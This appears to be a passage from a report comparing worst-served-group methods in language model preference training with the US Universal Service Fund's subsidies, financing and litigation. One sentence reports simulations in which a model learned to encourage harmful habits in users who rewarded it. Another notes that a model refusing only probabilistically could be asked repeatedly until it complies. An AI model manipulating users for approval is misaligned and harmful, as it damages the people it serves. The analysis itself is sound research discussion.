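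The method improved the worst score by an average of 13.7% across five models and both subjects, compared with using no added prompt. Most of that gain came from simply having a good prompt. By the paper's scores, the single prompt with the best average improved the worst score by 12.2%, and the one with the best worst score improved it by 12.3%. Mixing prompts added about 1.5 points. Because the mixture chooses prompts at random, it protects a group on average but not in every conversation.

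Language made little difference in this experiment, which is unsurprising for English and Chinese. Answers were consistently less complete when the question suggested the user knew little about health or finance. Those users are the least likely to notice what is missing, so their ratings may not reflect the problem.

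## Preference training that protects the worst-served group

Most of the worst-group training described so far used tasks with correct answers. In preference training, two groups may want different answers to the same prompt, and the data may not show who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) infers the groups from people's choices, then trains one model that answers every group the same way. Group robust preference optimization (2024) needs group labels from the start and gives the model each user's group as input.

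### Sorting raters, then training for the group doing worst

Chakraborty and colleagues sort raters by expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting a model to each guess. The developer decides how many groups to look for and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For each rater, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to that rater's actual choices. Do this with every reward model, and assign the rater to the one with the highest product.
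2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons made by its own raters.

Suppose a rater made three comparisons. The first group's reward model gives her choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.34. The second group's model gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.09, so the algorithm assigns her to the first group. In a test with 60 simulated raters, the algorithm put everyone in the right group after four rounds. The test was easy because each rater followed one of two opposite instructions. Real raters may not fall into two groups, but the algorithm will still divide them into as many groups as the developer specified.

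The language model then trains in rounds. In each round, the algorithm computes every group's average score for the current policy's answers and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, with the usual KL penalty.

The published algorithm compares raw scores from different reward models, although those scores have no natural zero. If one group's scores all happened to be 5 points higher, the algorithm might never train for that group. A developer therefore has to put the scores on a common scale first, for example by subtracting each group's average score under the starting model. The algorithm would then protect the group that has gained least from training, which may not be the group that the model serves worst.

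### What MaxMin-RLHF gained

The main experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could. The second pair wanted concise or very informative answers, and the third wanted friendly or unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the raters. It also judged, on each group's behalf, whether the trained model's answer to each of 50 prompts was better than the original model's.

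The table gives the win rate for the first group in each pair, then for the second. In the last column, the second group is the minority.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward model, 1:1 | Single reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary / PhD level | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Concise / informative | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| Friendly / unfriendly | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

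Compared with a single reward model trained at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points, and the majority lost nothing in any pair. This suggests that the groups' wishes were compatible, which is surprising given their instructions. If GPT-4 had judged only how easy an answer was to understand, every answer that won for one group would have lost for the other, and the two win rates would add up to about 100%. The sums are between 99.9% and 101% for the 10:1 models, but between 110.5% and 117.5% for MaxMin-RLHF. GPT-4 must also have rewarded something that suited both groups, perhaps general helpfulness, which MaxMin-RLHF improved. The experiment is weak evidence about groups whose wishes are opposed, since any gain for the minority would mean a loss for the majority.

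The 10:1 comparison also overstates the method's benefit. Chakraborty and colleagues describe sorting an even mix of raters and report one MaxMin-RLHF result for each pair, so the closest comparison is with the single reward model trained at 1:1. Compared with that model, MaxMin-RLHF raised the worse-served group's win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 prompts, the sampling error on each win rate is about seven points, so none of these gains is clearly distinguishable from chance, and the test could also have missed a loss of several points for the majority.

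### Reweighting a direct preference loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without a reward model. They build on direct preference optimization, which runs the ideal solution of RLHF backwards. That solution multiplies the probability of each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. The answer's score therefore follows from that factor:

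$$r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \rho(y) + \log Z(x)]$$

The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss for the policy itself, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected:

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)$$

Before training, the policy equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at $\beta = 0.5$ falls to 0.41.

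Ramesh and colleagues make two changes. They add the group's name to each prompt, so that one model can learn to answer different groups differently. They also weight the groups' losses, with $N$ comparisons in total and $N_g$ from group $g$:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply its group's weight by $e^{\eta \ell N/N_g}$, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
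3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight times $N/N_g$.

This is the exponential reweighting used in group DRO, with a correction for small groups coming up less often. A group that supplies a tenth of the data comes up one time in ten, so its loss counts ten times as much when it does.

Naming the group in the prompt changes the problem more than the weights do. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the policy can give any probability to any answer, one policy is ideal under both the average and worst-group objectives, because it can give each group its own best answer. The groups then compete only for the model's limited capacity and training. In the earlier example, if one model could treat the 90 and the 10 as separate audiences, there would be no need to choose among models P, Q and R.

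In simulations with 300 comparisons and two groups, the method's advantage depended on why one group did badly. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights that corrected for size did almost as well. When one group's preferences were harder to learn, fixed weights couldn't correct for that, and the adaptive weights did better. But some versions of the method overfitted, and in two simulated settings one version chose worse answers for the worst-served group than ordinary training did. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn.

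They warn that the worst-group objective may be too conservative and damage average performance. Their alternative is to minimize a mixture:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

Here $L_g$ is a group's loss, $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight and $\chi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With two groups, equal fixed weights and $\chi = 0.5$, each group's total weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75. The researchers leave open how to choose $\chi$, and therefore how much the worst-served group should count.

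### Five countries on one model

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on real opinions using Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and international survey questions. They took answers from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named a country and asked for the best response to a question. The most popular option in that country counted as the preferred answer, and another option, picked at random, counted as the rejected one.

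The researchers compared ordinary preference training with their reweighted version, using a squared-error form of the loss for both. On average over five runs, reweighting lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-served country, and narrowed the differences between countries.

The worst-served groups were numbers 2 and 5. If the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data. Both groups were behind before preference training began, which the researchers attribute to the base model. A developer who assumed that the countries with the least data needed help would have given extra weight to the wrong groups, China and India.

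Each test set held only a tenth of a country's questions, about 31 for China and 71 for Japan. The task also differs considerably from serving users. A model gets a perfect score for Egypt by always picking the most popular Egyptian opinion, so the method does nothing for Egyptians who hold other opinions. Every prompt names its country, so no answer has to satisfy people from two countries.

### What happens as the minority shrinks

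MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's comparisons. A small group therefore gets an unreliable reward model, and whenever that group is worst off, the policy trains on that model's scores. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) measured this effect and proposed a remedy.

Their reward model has a shared layer, which learns from everybody's comparisons which features of an answer people care about, and a small set of weights on those features for each group. In their analysis, the bound on the error of a separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's own number of comparisons, while the bound with the shared layer shrinks with the square root of the total. For a minority that supplies 1% of the data, the shared layer would make the bound about ten times smaller, other things being equal. The model still has to learn each group's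 weights from that group's own comparisons, but there are far fewer weights to learn than in a whole reward model.

They compared the two methods on film reviews and school mathematics. For the reviews, the majority wanted short ones, while the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also preferred them short. For the mathematics, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions, the minority mainly wanted detailed step-by-step reasoning, and both cared somewhat about correct answers. The table gives the minority's average satisfaction with the trained model. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF on the groups' true preferences would score 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics.

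| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |

On the reviews, MaxMin-RLHF served the minority steadily worse as that group's share of the data fell, and the shared layer prevented more than half of that decline. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did badly once the minority's share fell to 10%. At 5%, its answers beat those of the policy trained on true preferences only 4.9% of the time, compared with 25.3% for SharedRep-RLHF and the 50% expected of an equally good policy.

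The mathematics results are less regular than the theory predicts. MaxMin-RLHF did worse when the minority supplied 5% of the data than when it supplied 1%, and SharedRep-RLHF generally did worse as the minority grew. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better than SharedRep-RLHF. Learning from the majority may help a group with little data and hurt it once it has more. But the irregular pattern suggests that results vary between training runs by much more than the stated margins of error, which are 0.004 or less. Both tasks also favor a shared layer, because Mukherjee and colleagues gave the groups a preference in common. The scores are for the minority alone, so they don't show what the majority lost.

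Identifying the worst-served group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues derive how many comparisons are enough to do so. They measure the gap between groups by how varied each group's ideal answers are, and halving the gap between the worst-served group and the next multiplies the number of comparisons by about 16. The worst-off rule therefore needs the most data when a small group is only slightly worse served than the next.

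### A separate model for each user

These methods all train one model to serve people who want different things. If each user had a model fitted to them, the developer might not have to choose between users. Gârbacea (2026) argues for this approach in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. Averaging preferences produces a model for an average user who may not exist, and it suits someone in the minority on formality, detail and style badly in all three respects. Gârbacea claims that personalization would serve such people much better without serving the majority worse, and cites gains of 15–30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks.

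Cost is a smaller obstacle to personalization than it seems. A small adapter, a set of extra parameters attached to a shared model, can provide much of the personalization, so a developer doesn't need to store a whole model for every user. Gârbacea cites a system that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor. A developer can also put a user's preferences and past conversations in the prompt.

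The claim that minorities would benefit is harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues tested reward models that receive information about the user, and accuracy for minority tastes varied widely. VPL infers a hidden description of each user, GPO learns to represent users from examples of their choices, and P-RLHF learns a separate list of numbers for every user. "Reweighted" gives minority users extra weight in training, and PAFO, the researchers' own method, combines specialist models. The last row is a P-RLHF model trained further on the minority alone. Each cell gives accuracy for the minority, then the majority.

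| Reward model | Personal-LLM | DSP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no user information | 56.7% / 87.9% | 31.5% / 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% / 86.7% | 30.9% / 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% / 88.8% | 33.7% / 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% / 89.3% | 69.7% / 78.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.3% / 90.1% | 72.7% / 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% / 91.1% | 74.5% / 78.7% |
| Minority specialist | 86.7% / 74.5% | 82.7% / 49.4% |

VPL and GPO were hardly better for the minority than a model given no information about its users, and on Personal-LLM they were worse. P-RLHF was much better, but it still predicted the minority's choices less accurately than the majority's, by 19 points on one benchmark and 9 on the other. The majority's comparisons dominate the parameters that all users share.

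The specialist predicted the minority's tastes about as well as the other models predicted the majority's, so the minority's tastes were not especially hard to learn. On DSP, however, the specialist did no better than guessing for the majority. A developer could serve both groups well by keeping a specialist for each and sending each user to the right one, but Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually don't know which group a user belongs to once a model is in use. PAFO doesn't need group labels at that stage, but it recovers only part of what the specialist achieved.

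So a personalized model can still face a choice between the average and the worst-served group. On DSP, reweighting raised P-RLHF's accuracy by 3.1 points for the minority and lowered it by 2.0 for the majority. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points, and the change would improve a weighted average only if each minority user counted nearly four times as much as each majority user. But the trade-off is not inevitable. On Personal-LLM, reweighting helped both groups, and PAFO improved on P-RLHF for both groups on both benchmarks.

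Some people would have no personalized model. New users have no history, and Gârbacea recommends letting users opt out of personalization or delete their data. They all need a default model, which the developer has to train for many people at once. Personalization also can't easily add abilities that the shared model lacks. For example, a prompt can make answers more formal, but storing a few of a user's preferences won't teach the model Twi.

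Fitting a model to each user's approval also risks making it manipulative. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a language model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so. Gârbacea takes this risk seriously but argues that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation, and that transparency and user control can keep the risk manageable. User control would offer little protection in the simulated case, however, because the harmed users liked the answers they got.

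### Answers that users have to share

Gârbacea would let tone, length, format and technical level vary with the user, because they mainly affect the person asking. Varying responses on value-laden or emotionally charged topics would require safeguards. Gârbacea would keep factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the treatment of content that could harm other people the same for everyone.

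A refusal policy, which determines which requests a model turns down, belongs in the last category. If a model explained how to break into someone's email account to any user who preferred permissive answers, the account's owner couldn't protect themselves by choosing the strictest settings. The developer has to set one threshold for everybody, although people disagree about where it should be and its mistakes affect some groups more than others. Some safety filters, for example, block far more harmless requests in Chicano English than in Standard American English. The developer therefore has to choose between the average and the worst-served group, and some of the people affected may not use the model at all.

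The same is true of any decision by an AI system that affects several people. Wojtowicz and colleagues' examples include allocating donated kidneys and charitable food. A hospital can't settle a disagreement over one kidney by giving each patient a personalized answer.

Shared decisions also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If a developer protects whoever reports the greatest loss, everyone has an incentive to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody can gain by lying. One rule decides each question by a vote on which option people prefer. But this ignores how strongly they feel, which a developer needs to know to identify the worst-off. Another rule follows the preferences of one participant chosen at random, so a group that makes up a tenth of the population gets its way a tenth of the time. The researchers prove that a single model can reproduce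 the expected effects of this lottery by giving different answers with suitable probabilities. That might be acceptable for some decisions, but it would work badly for refusals. If a model refused a dangerous request nine times in ten, the user could keep asking until it complied.

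## Universal telephone service in the United States

Telephone regulators can measure in dollars the cost of serving the hardest-to-reach customers. A line to a remote farm can cost many times as much as one to a city apartment. If all customers paid the full cost of their own lines, most bills would fall slightly, but some rural customers would pay far more or go without. The United States instead pays companies to serve expensive areas and collects the money from other customers. Its Universal Service Fund spends over $8 billion a year. The policy resembles the floor rule because it aims to bring rural service up to a standard rather than to do as much as possible for the worst-served customer.

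### From one network to a telephone in every home

In the early 1900s, many American towns had two telephone companies whose customers couldn't call each other, so a shop might need two telephones. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, campaigned against this with the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Regulators and companies later treated the slogan as an early promise of a telephone for every household. The communications scholar Milton Mueller disputed this in his 1997 history of the telephone system. He argued that Vail meant a single network on which any subscriber could call any other, and that the slogan was a case for monopoly rather than subsidies. According to Mueller, "universal service" took on its modern meaning of a telephone for every household in the 1970s, when AT&T was defending its monopoly against new long-distance competitors.

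Others trace the modern meaning back further. The Congressional Research Service's *The Universal Service Fund Contribution Base* (2026) calls universal service the cornerstone of the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Act set the goal of making service available "so far as possible, to all the people of the United States", at reasonable charges, but it did not set up a fund or specify who should pay.

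The two meanings of universal service lead to different policies. Joining separate networks helps nearly everyone who has a telephone, but running a line to a farm whose bills will never cover the cost means charging someone else for it.

### Cross-subsidies that nobody could see

While AT&T was a regulated monopoly, regulators could make some customers subsidize others by setting prices. *Financing Universal Telephone Service* (Webre 2005), a Congressional Budget Office paper, describes how profits from business and long-distance customers helped to pay for service in expensive areas. Regulators also averaged prices, so callers paid no more on a quiet rural route than on a busy one, although calls on busy routes cost less to carry. Letter post is often priced the same way. Royal Mail, for example, charges one price for every address in the United Kingdom.

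According to Einhorn's *Universal Service* (1997), rules in the mid-1990s assigned a quarter of the cost of an ordinary local line, about $6 a month, to interstate service. A household paid at most $3.50 of that as a monthly charge. Long-distance companies paid the rest through a per-minute charge on calls and passed it on to callers, but no bill showed the transfer.

Economists disagreed about how large these transfers were. Among the estimates that Einhorn collected, one put the total at $18 billion to $21 billion a year and another at $3.9 billion, while a consumer group maintained that there was no subsidy. The dispute was over how to treat shared costs. The same line carries local and long-distance calls, so the estimated cost of local service depends on how much of the line's cost is assigned to it.

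Hidden cross-subsidies also depend on customers having no other provider. Suppose 90 city customers cost $10 a month each to serve and 10 rural customers cost $60 each. A single price of $15 covers the total, with each city customer paying $5 more than cost and each rural customer $45 less. A rival that serves only the city can then offer lines at $12. If half the city customers switch, the first company has to charge about $19 to break even, so more city customers leave. If they all leave, the rural customers have to pay the full $60 each.

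In the 1980s, large businesses were already installing private wires, microwave towers and satellite links to avoid the overpriced public network. Einhorn notes that these investments saved the businesses money but were often inefficient for the economy.

Congress opened telephone markets to competition in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, and section 254 of that law replaced the hidden transfers with an explicit one. Interstate carriers pay into a fund, and carriers in areas that are expensive to serve draw on it. In the example, the fund would collect $5 from every city customer, whichever company served them, so the rival could no longer win customers just by avoiding the cost of rural service.

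The 1996 law left some hidden subsidies in place. Webre observed in 2005 that states still set some prices above cost to keep others below it. Replacing hidden subsidies with explicit ones also made universal service look more expensive. High Cost spending doubled from $1.7 billion in 1999 to $3.4 billion in 2004, but more than $1.1 billion of the 2004 total came from two programs that replaced charges previously hidden in long-distance prices.

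Reweighting training data works like a hidden cross-subsidy. If a developer triples the weight on a minority's examples, majority users may get slightly worse answers without knowing why. Publishing each group's results before and after the change would make the transfer explicit and give the people who lose from it something specific to object to, as telephone customers have had since 1996.

### Four programs and who qualifies

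Section 254 defines universal service as "an evolving level" of service, which the FCC revises as technology changes, so the guaranteed minimum has risen from voice calls to broadband. The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private nonprofit that the FCC set up in 1997, runs the fund's four programs. The spending figures below come from USAC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Program | Who qualifies | What it provides | Spending in 2025 |
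|---|---|---|---|
| High Cost | Carriers serving rural, island and other expensive areas | Payments that let them charge prices close to urban ones | $4.55 billion |
| E-Rate | Schools and libraries | Discounts on internet service, larger in poor and rural areas | $2.38 billion |
| Lifeline | Low-income households | Up to $9.25 a month off a phone or internet bill, or $34.25 on Tribal lands | $0.92 billion |
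| Rural Health Care | Public and nonprofit health providers that are rural or belong to a mostly rural group | Subsidized connections | $0.60 billion |

A household qualifies for Lifeline if its income is at or below 135% of the federal poverty guideline, or if a member receives certain other benefits, such as Medicaid. Over eight million subscribers had the discount at the end of 2025. The High Cost program pays carriers regardless of their customers' incomes, so a wealthy owner of a remote ranch benefits as much as a farmworker next door.

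High Cost spends almost five times as much as Lifeline, although in the 1990s poverty kept more people off the network than distance did. About 6.2 million households had no telephone in July 1994. By Einhorn's figures, 64% of them were low-income families in metropolitan areas. Even in rural areas, low incomes accounted for 90% of the shortfall in subscription and isolation for 10%. A regulator who wanted to help the households most likely to lack a telephone would have started with the urban poor. Distance probably matters more for broadband, since even a rich household can't buy a fast connection if no company has built one nearby.

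### A percentage of a shrinking base

The fund gets its money from a levy on carriers' interstate and international revenue, most of which comes from voice service. Every quarter, the FCC sets the levy's percentage, called the contribution factor, to cover the fund's expected costs. Carriers may pass the levy on to customers but may not add a markup. At a factor of 42%, a customer with $10 of interstate charges pays up to $4.20 extra.

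The revenue that carriers report includes the levy they collect from customers. To avoid charging the levy on itself, the FCC subtracts the fund's costs from that revenue before calculating the contribution factor.

| Revenue that carriers report | Revenue without the levy | Contribution factor |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $8 billion | 25% |
| $8 billion | $6 billion | 33% |
| $7 billion | $5 billion | 40% |
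| $6 billion | $4 billion | 50% |

Between the first row and the last, reported revenue falls by 40% and the factor doubles, although the fund spends no more. Each further loss of $1 billion also raises the factor by more than the one before. (The FCC allows another 1% for unpaid bills, which the table leaves out.)

The FCC's *Proposed Third Quarter 2026 Universal Service Contribution Factor* (2026) calculated a factor of 38.8% from costs of $2.00 billion and revenue of $7.22 billion. Without $125 million in unspent E-Rate money, which the FCC used to reduce the factor, it would have been about 42%. USAC's *Federal Universal Service Support Mechanisms Quarterly Contribution Base* (2026) put the next quarter's revenue at $6.91 billion, and the factor rose to 42% (Neenan, 2026, *USF Contribution Factor to Hit 42 Percent in Q4*). The drop in revenue alone would have raised it to 41.3%. In November,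 *USF Contribution Factor to Hit Record 48.3% in First Quarter of 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the factor would rise to 48.3% the following quarter, the highest in the fund's history.

The factor more than doubled in ten years, from 17.9% in spring 2016 to 37.0% in spring 2026. The Congressional Research Service attributes the increase mainly to falling voice revenue, because the fund's annual spending stayed roughly stable from 2016 to 2025. Growth in spending mattered more in the fund's early years. Webre found that the revenue base shrank by 5% between 2000 and 2003 while spending grew by 32%. The base was about $77 billion a year in 2003 and is now less than $28 billion a year, at the rate for the last quarter of 2026.

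Once the subsidy was made explicit, customers could no longer avoid it by changing telephone companies, but they can still avoid it by changing services. A household that replaces its long-distance calls with video calls stops paying the levy on them, though it may still call relatives over a subsidized rural network. The levy continues to fall on people who haven't switched, and the formula doesn't exempt the poor, so a low-income caller without a Lifeline discount helps pay for a wealthy ranch owner's line.

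### Who may run the fund, and who should pay

Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, has challenged the Universal Service Fund in court for years. It argued that Congress had given away its power to tax by letting the FCC decide how much to collect, and that the FCC had passed this power on to a private company. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2024 that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) and upheld the core of the funding system.

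The next challenge succeeded on narrower grounds. On October 15, 2026, a three-judge Fifth Circuit panel held in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026) that the FCC had broken a law on government corporations by creating USAC without specific permission from Congress. The panel cancelled the 38.1% factor for the last quarter of 2025, which the FCC had calculated from USAC's projections. The ruling directly affects only that factor, but *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and Stokes, 2026) points out that the same reasoning threatens USAC itself, which has run the fund for nearly 30 years.

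On November 30, the FCC asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case (Neenan, 2026, *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*). Consumer groups and NTCA, which represents rural broadband companies, also appealed. The FCC warned that the ruling could disrupt the fund as soon as it takes effect, which could happen in the second week of December.

Congress could settle the question of USAC's authority by passing a law, but it would still have to decide who pays. The Congressional Research Service sets out several options. Charging broadband revenue would lower the percentage charged, since it would apply to far more money, but broadband customers would see a new charge. Paying for the programs from general taxes would remove the charge from telephone bills. Critics object that the programs would then depend on annual budget negotiations, making it harder for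 carriers to plan long-term investments.

Another proposal is to charge the companies that send the most data over the networks. *USF Reform Could Put Hyperscalers, Data Centers on the Hook* (Keith, 2026) reports that former FCC officials and broadband advocates see cloud providers and the largest data-center companies as possible contributors. AI companies would help pay for rural broadband. Carriers support charging internet companies, arguing that these companies earn large sums from networks they don't help fund. The internet companies reply that they already invest heavily in infrastructure, that the FCC has no authority over them, and that their revenue may be too unstable to rely on. *Prominent Republicans Continue to Question USF's Future without Reforms* (Hearn, 2026) reports that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a former chair of the House committee that oversees the FCC, wants Congress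 to overhaul the fund before it considers any new source of money.

### Reasons to guarantee service

One of Einhorn's two justifications for universal service is that each new subscriber benefits everyone who might call that person. Suppose a line costs $30 a month, the household values it at $22, and its friends, doctor and suppliers would together pay $12 to be able to reach it. Connecting the household is worth $34 in total, more than it costs, but the household won't buy the line at full price. An $8 subsidy would lower the price to the $22 the household is willing to pay.

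This argument supports subsidies only for households that would otherwise go without. It also applies only weakly to AI, because a chatbot doesn't become more useful to English speakers when its Yoruba improves.

Einhorn's other justification for universal service is that immediate access to a telephone can save lives and property. This supports a minimum level of service for everyone more than equal service, since a basic line is enough to call an ambulance. The argument applies more readily to AI models if people come to rely on them for urgent medical or legal questions.

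Supporters also argue that rural areas need affordable connections to keep their businesses, schools and clinics. Rural hospitals use subsidized lines to treat distant patients by video. The Brattle Group, a consultancy, estimated in 2026 that ending E-Rate would reduce U.S. economic output by $4.2 billion. E-Rate's supporters commissioned that estimate, and output is an imperfect measure of whether a program is worth its cost.

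The guarantee made a large difference for some customers, which a small national average can hide. Einhorn reports that without the support available in the early 1990s, rates in New Mexico would have risen by $35.67 a month, and the highest monthly charge would have been $122.32.

### How many homes the subsidies added

Most rural households would probably have bought telephone service without subsidies. Einhorn cites a 1993 study in which 92.7% of them were willing and able to pay the full cost of service. In 2000, the economists Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer estimated that ending the High Cost subsidies would reduce telephone subscription by only about 0.5%.

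The hidden subsidies may even have kept some people off the network. Telephone subscription rose during the 1980s although regulators were raising the monthly charge for a line. The economists Jerry Hausman, Timothy Tardiff and Alexander Belinfante attribute this to the fall in long-distance prices that the higher monthly charges allowed. Many households without a telephone were former customers whose long-distance bills had been higher than average. The subsidies had raised long-distance prices, which mattered more to these households than the monthly charge.

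The economists Thomas Hazlett and Scott Wallsten made the best-known criticism of the High Cost program. According to Telecompetitor's *Report Attacks Universal Service Program*, they calculated that it had cost $64 billion since 1998 and brought telephone service to at most 600,000 additional homes, or about $106,000 per home. Those homes make up about half of one percent of American households, in line with Rosston and Wimmer's estimate. The program was then spending roughly $4.5 billion a year, or about $7,500 per added home. Hazlett and Wallsten argued that a rural household could get telephone and internet service by satellite for about $600 a year.

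NTCA replied that the money had paid for more than telephone service. Voice and data share some equipment, so payments for rural telephone networks also helped bring broadband to those areas. A calculation that counts only added telephone lines leaves out this benefit. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much of the $64 billion should be attributed to broadband.

The $106,000 figure also leaves out customers who would have had a telephone anyway. Much of the money went to their lines, and whatever part of it lowered their bills was a transfer from other customers, not a loss to the country. The program was therefore a very expensive way to add subscribers, but the figure doesn't measure total waste. Whether the transfer was worthwhile depends on how much more a dollar mattered to rural customers than to the people who paid it, and many rural customers were not poor.

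Part of the money may never have reached customers in any form. In *The Universal Service Fund*, Wallsten analyzed data from about 1,400 companies that received High Cost subsidies between 1998 and 2008 and found that about 59 cents of each dollar went to general and administrative expenses, which include planning, personnel and government relations. A telephone company needs some administration, so this is not all waste, but a company that receives more when its costs are higher has little reason to keep them down.

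In 2010, the ten companies with the highest subsidies per line received between $5,826 and $24,000 per line. The FCC capped payments at $3,000 per line per year in 2011. NTCA said that few carriers had ever received such amounts, and an industry survey found that the average small company collected less than $600 per line.

### What it costs to raise a dollar

Customers lose more from a levy than it raises, because it also discourages calls. With a 42% levy, a call that costs 10 cents to provide sells for 14.2 cents. Someone willing to pay up to 12 cents doesn't make the call, so they lose 2 cents of benefit and the fund collects nothing.

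Hausman and another economist, Michael Riordan, estimated the total of these losses. Webre summarizes their results as a loss of $0.64 to $1.47 for every dollar the levy raised, compared with $0.25 to $0.40 for general federal taxes. Long-distance calls were a bad choice for a tax because people readily made fewer of them when the price rose. A fixed charge per telephone number would have done less damage, because people rarely gave up the line itself.

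These estimates can be roughly compared with the trade-offs in model training. If raising a dollar costs payers between $1.64 and $2.47 in total, and the whole dollar benefits rural customers, the transfer is worthwhile when a dollar matters 1.6 to 2.5 times as much to them as to the payers. If only 41 cents reaches them, as Wallsten's figures would imply if administration did nothing for customers, the required weight is between four and six. In the earlier example of three models, moving from P to Q required a weight of three, and moving from Q to R required 81. A regulator who pays for rural service this way therefore gives rural customers substantial priority, but far less than the worst-off rule can require.

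The estimates are too old to apply directly to the present levy. In 2004 the fund collected about 8% of its revenue base, and a higher rate usually does more harm per dollar raised. But most customers now have plans with unlimited calls, so the levy raises their monthly bill but not the price of an additional call. Even in 2005, when only about a quarter of consumer subscriptions had unlimited calls, Webre thought the estimates were probably too high.

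### Guarantees that remove the reason to save

The Rural Health Care program shows how the design of a guarantee can raise its cost. Under the original rules, a rural hospital paid the price of an equivalent connection in a nearby city, and the fund paid the rest. If the city price was $100 and the provider charged $300, the hospital paid $100 and the fund paid $200. If the provider raised its price to $900, the hospital still paid $100, so it had no reason to look for a cheaper provider.

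In 2014, the FCC began to offer an alternative under which the hospital pays 35% of the price. *Price Cap vs. Per-Unit Subsidies* (Dubey, Rabbani and Pinto, 2026) compares what 970 health providers paid in 2013 and 2014. For those that switched to the new rule on their own, prices fell by an average of 71%, and their own costs after the subsidy fell by 51%. Paying a share of the price gave them a reason to bargain, and they ended up better off than when the fund had protected them completely.

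The reform also let hospitals and clinics apply in groups, even if some members did not qualify for subsidies. Suppose one member qualifies and pays 35% of the price of its connection, another does not qualify, and each connection costs $100. The members pay $35 and $100, or $135 together. If the provider instead charges $150 for the qualifying member's connection and $50 for the other, it still receives $200, but the members pay $52.50 and $50, or $102.50 together. The fund pays the extra $32.50.

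Dubey and colleagues concluded that groups were doing this. Among providers that moved to group applications, costs after the subsidy rose by an average of 470%, which is hard to explain otherwise, since groups had the same 35% rule. The estimate is based on only 43 providers, and they chose for themselves whether to switch, so those that moved may have differed from those that didn't. Enforcement records provide some support for the conclusion. One company paid $42.1 million to settle a case about misreported prices, just 3.4% of the subsidies it had collected over the period.

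Providers with especially expensive connections had good reason to keep the original guarantee. Those that kept it in 2014 bought a small share of the program's total internet speed but accounted for more than half of its cost. A rule that protects the worst-served group whatever the cost can have the same problem, because the people who are, or appear to be, most expensive to serve can absorb most of the budget.

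### Whether companies built what they were paid for

The FCC now distributes much of its High Cost money through the Connect America Fund, a set of programs that pay carriers fixed monthly amounts to provide voice and broadband service in areas that lack it. Because the payments are fixed, a carrier keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, even if it does so by building slower connections than it promised, or none at all. The FCC therefore has to check that carriers deliver the service they promised.

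Carriers report the locations they have connected, and USAC checks a random sample. By September 2025 they had reported nearly 10 million locations. USAC had verified service at about 106,000 by the end of the year, or roughly one in a hundred. Nearly 1,000 carriers also tested their own networks' speed at about 41,000 subscribers' homes and businesses. These figures, which come from USAC itself, show how much checking took place but not how often carriers had failed to deliver.

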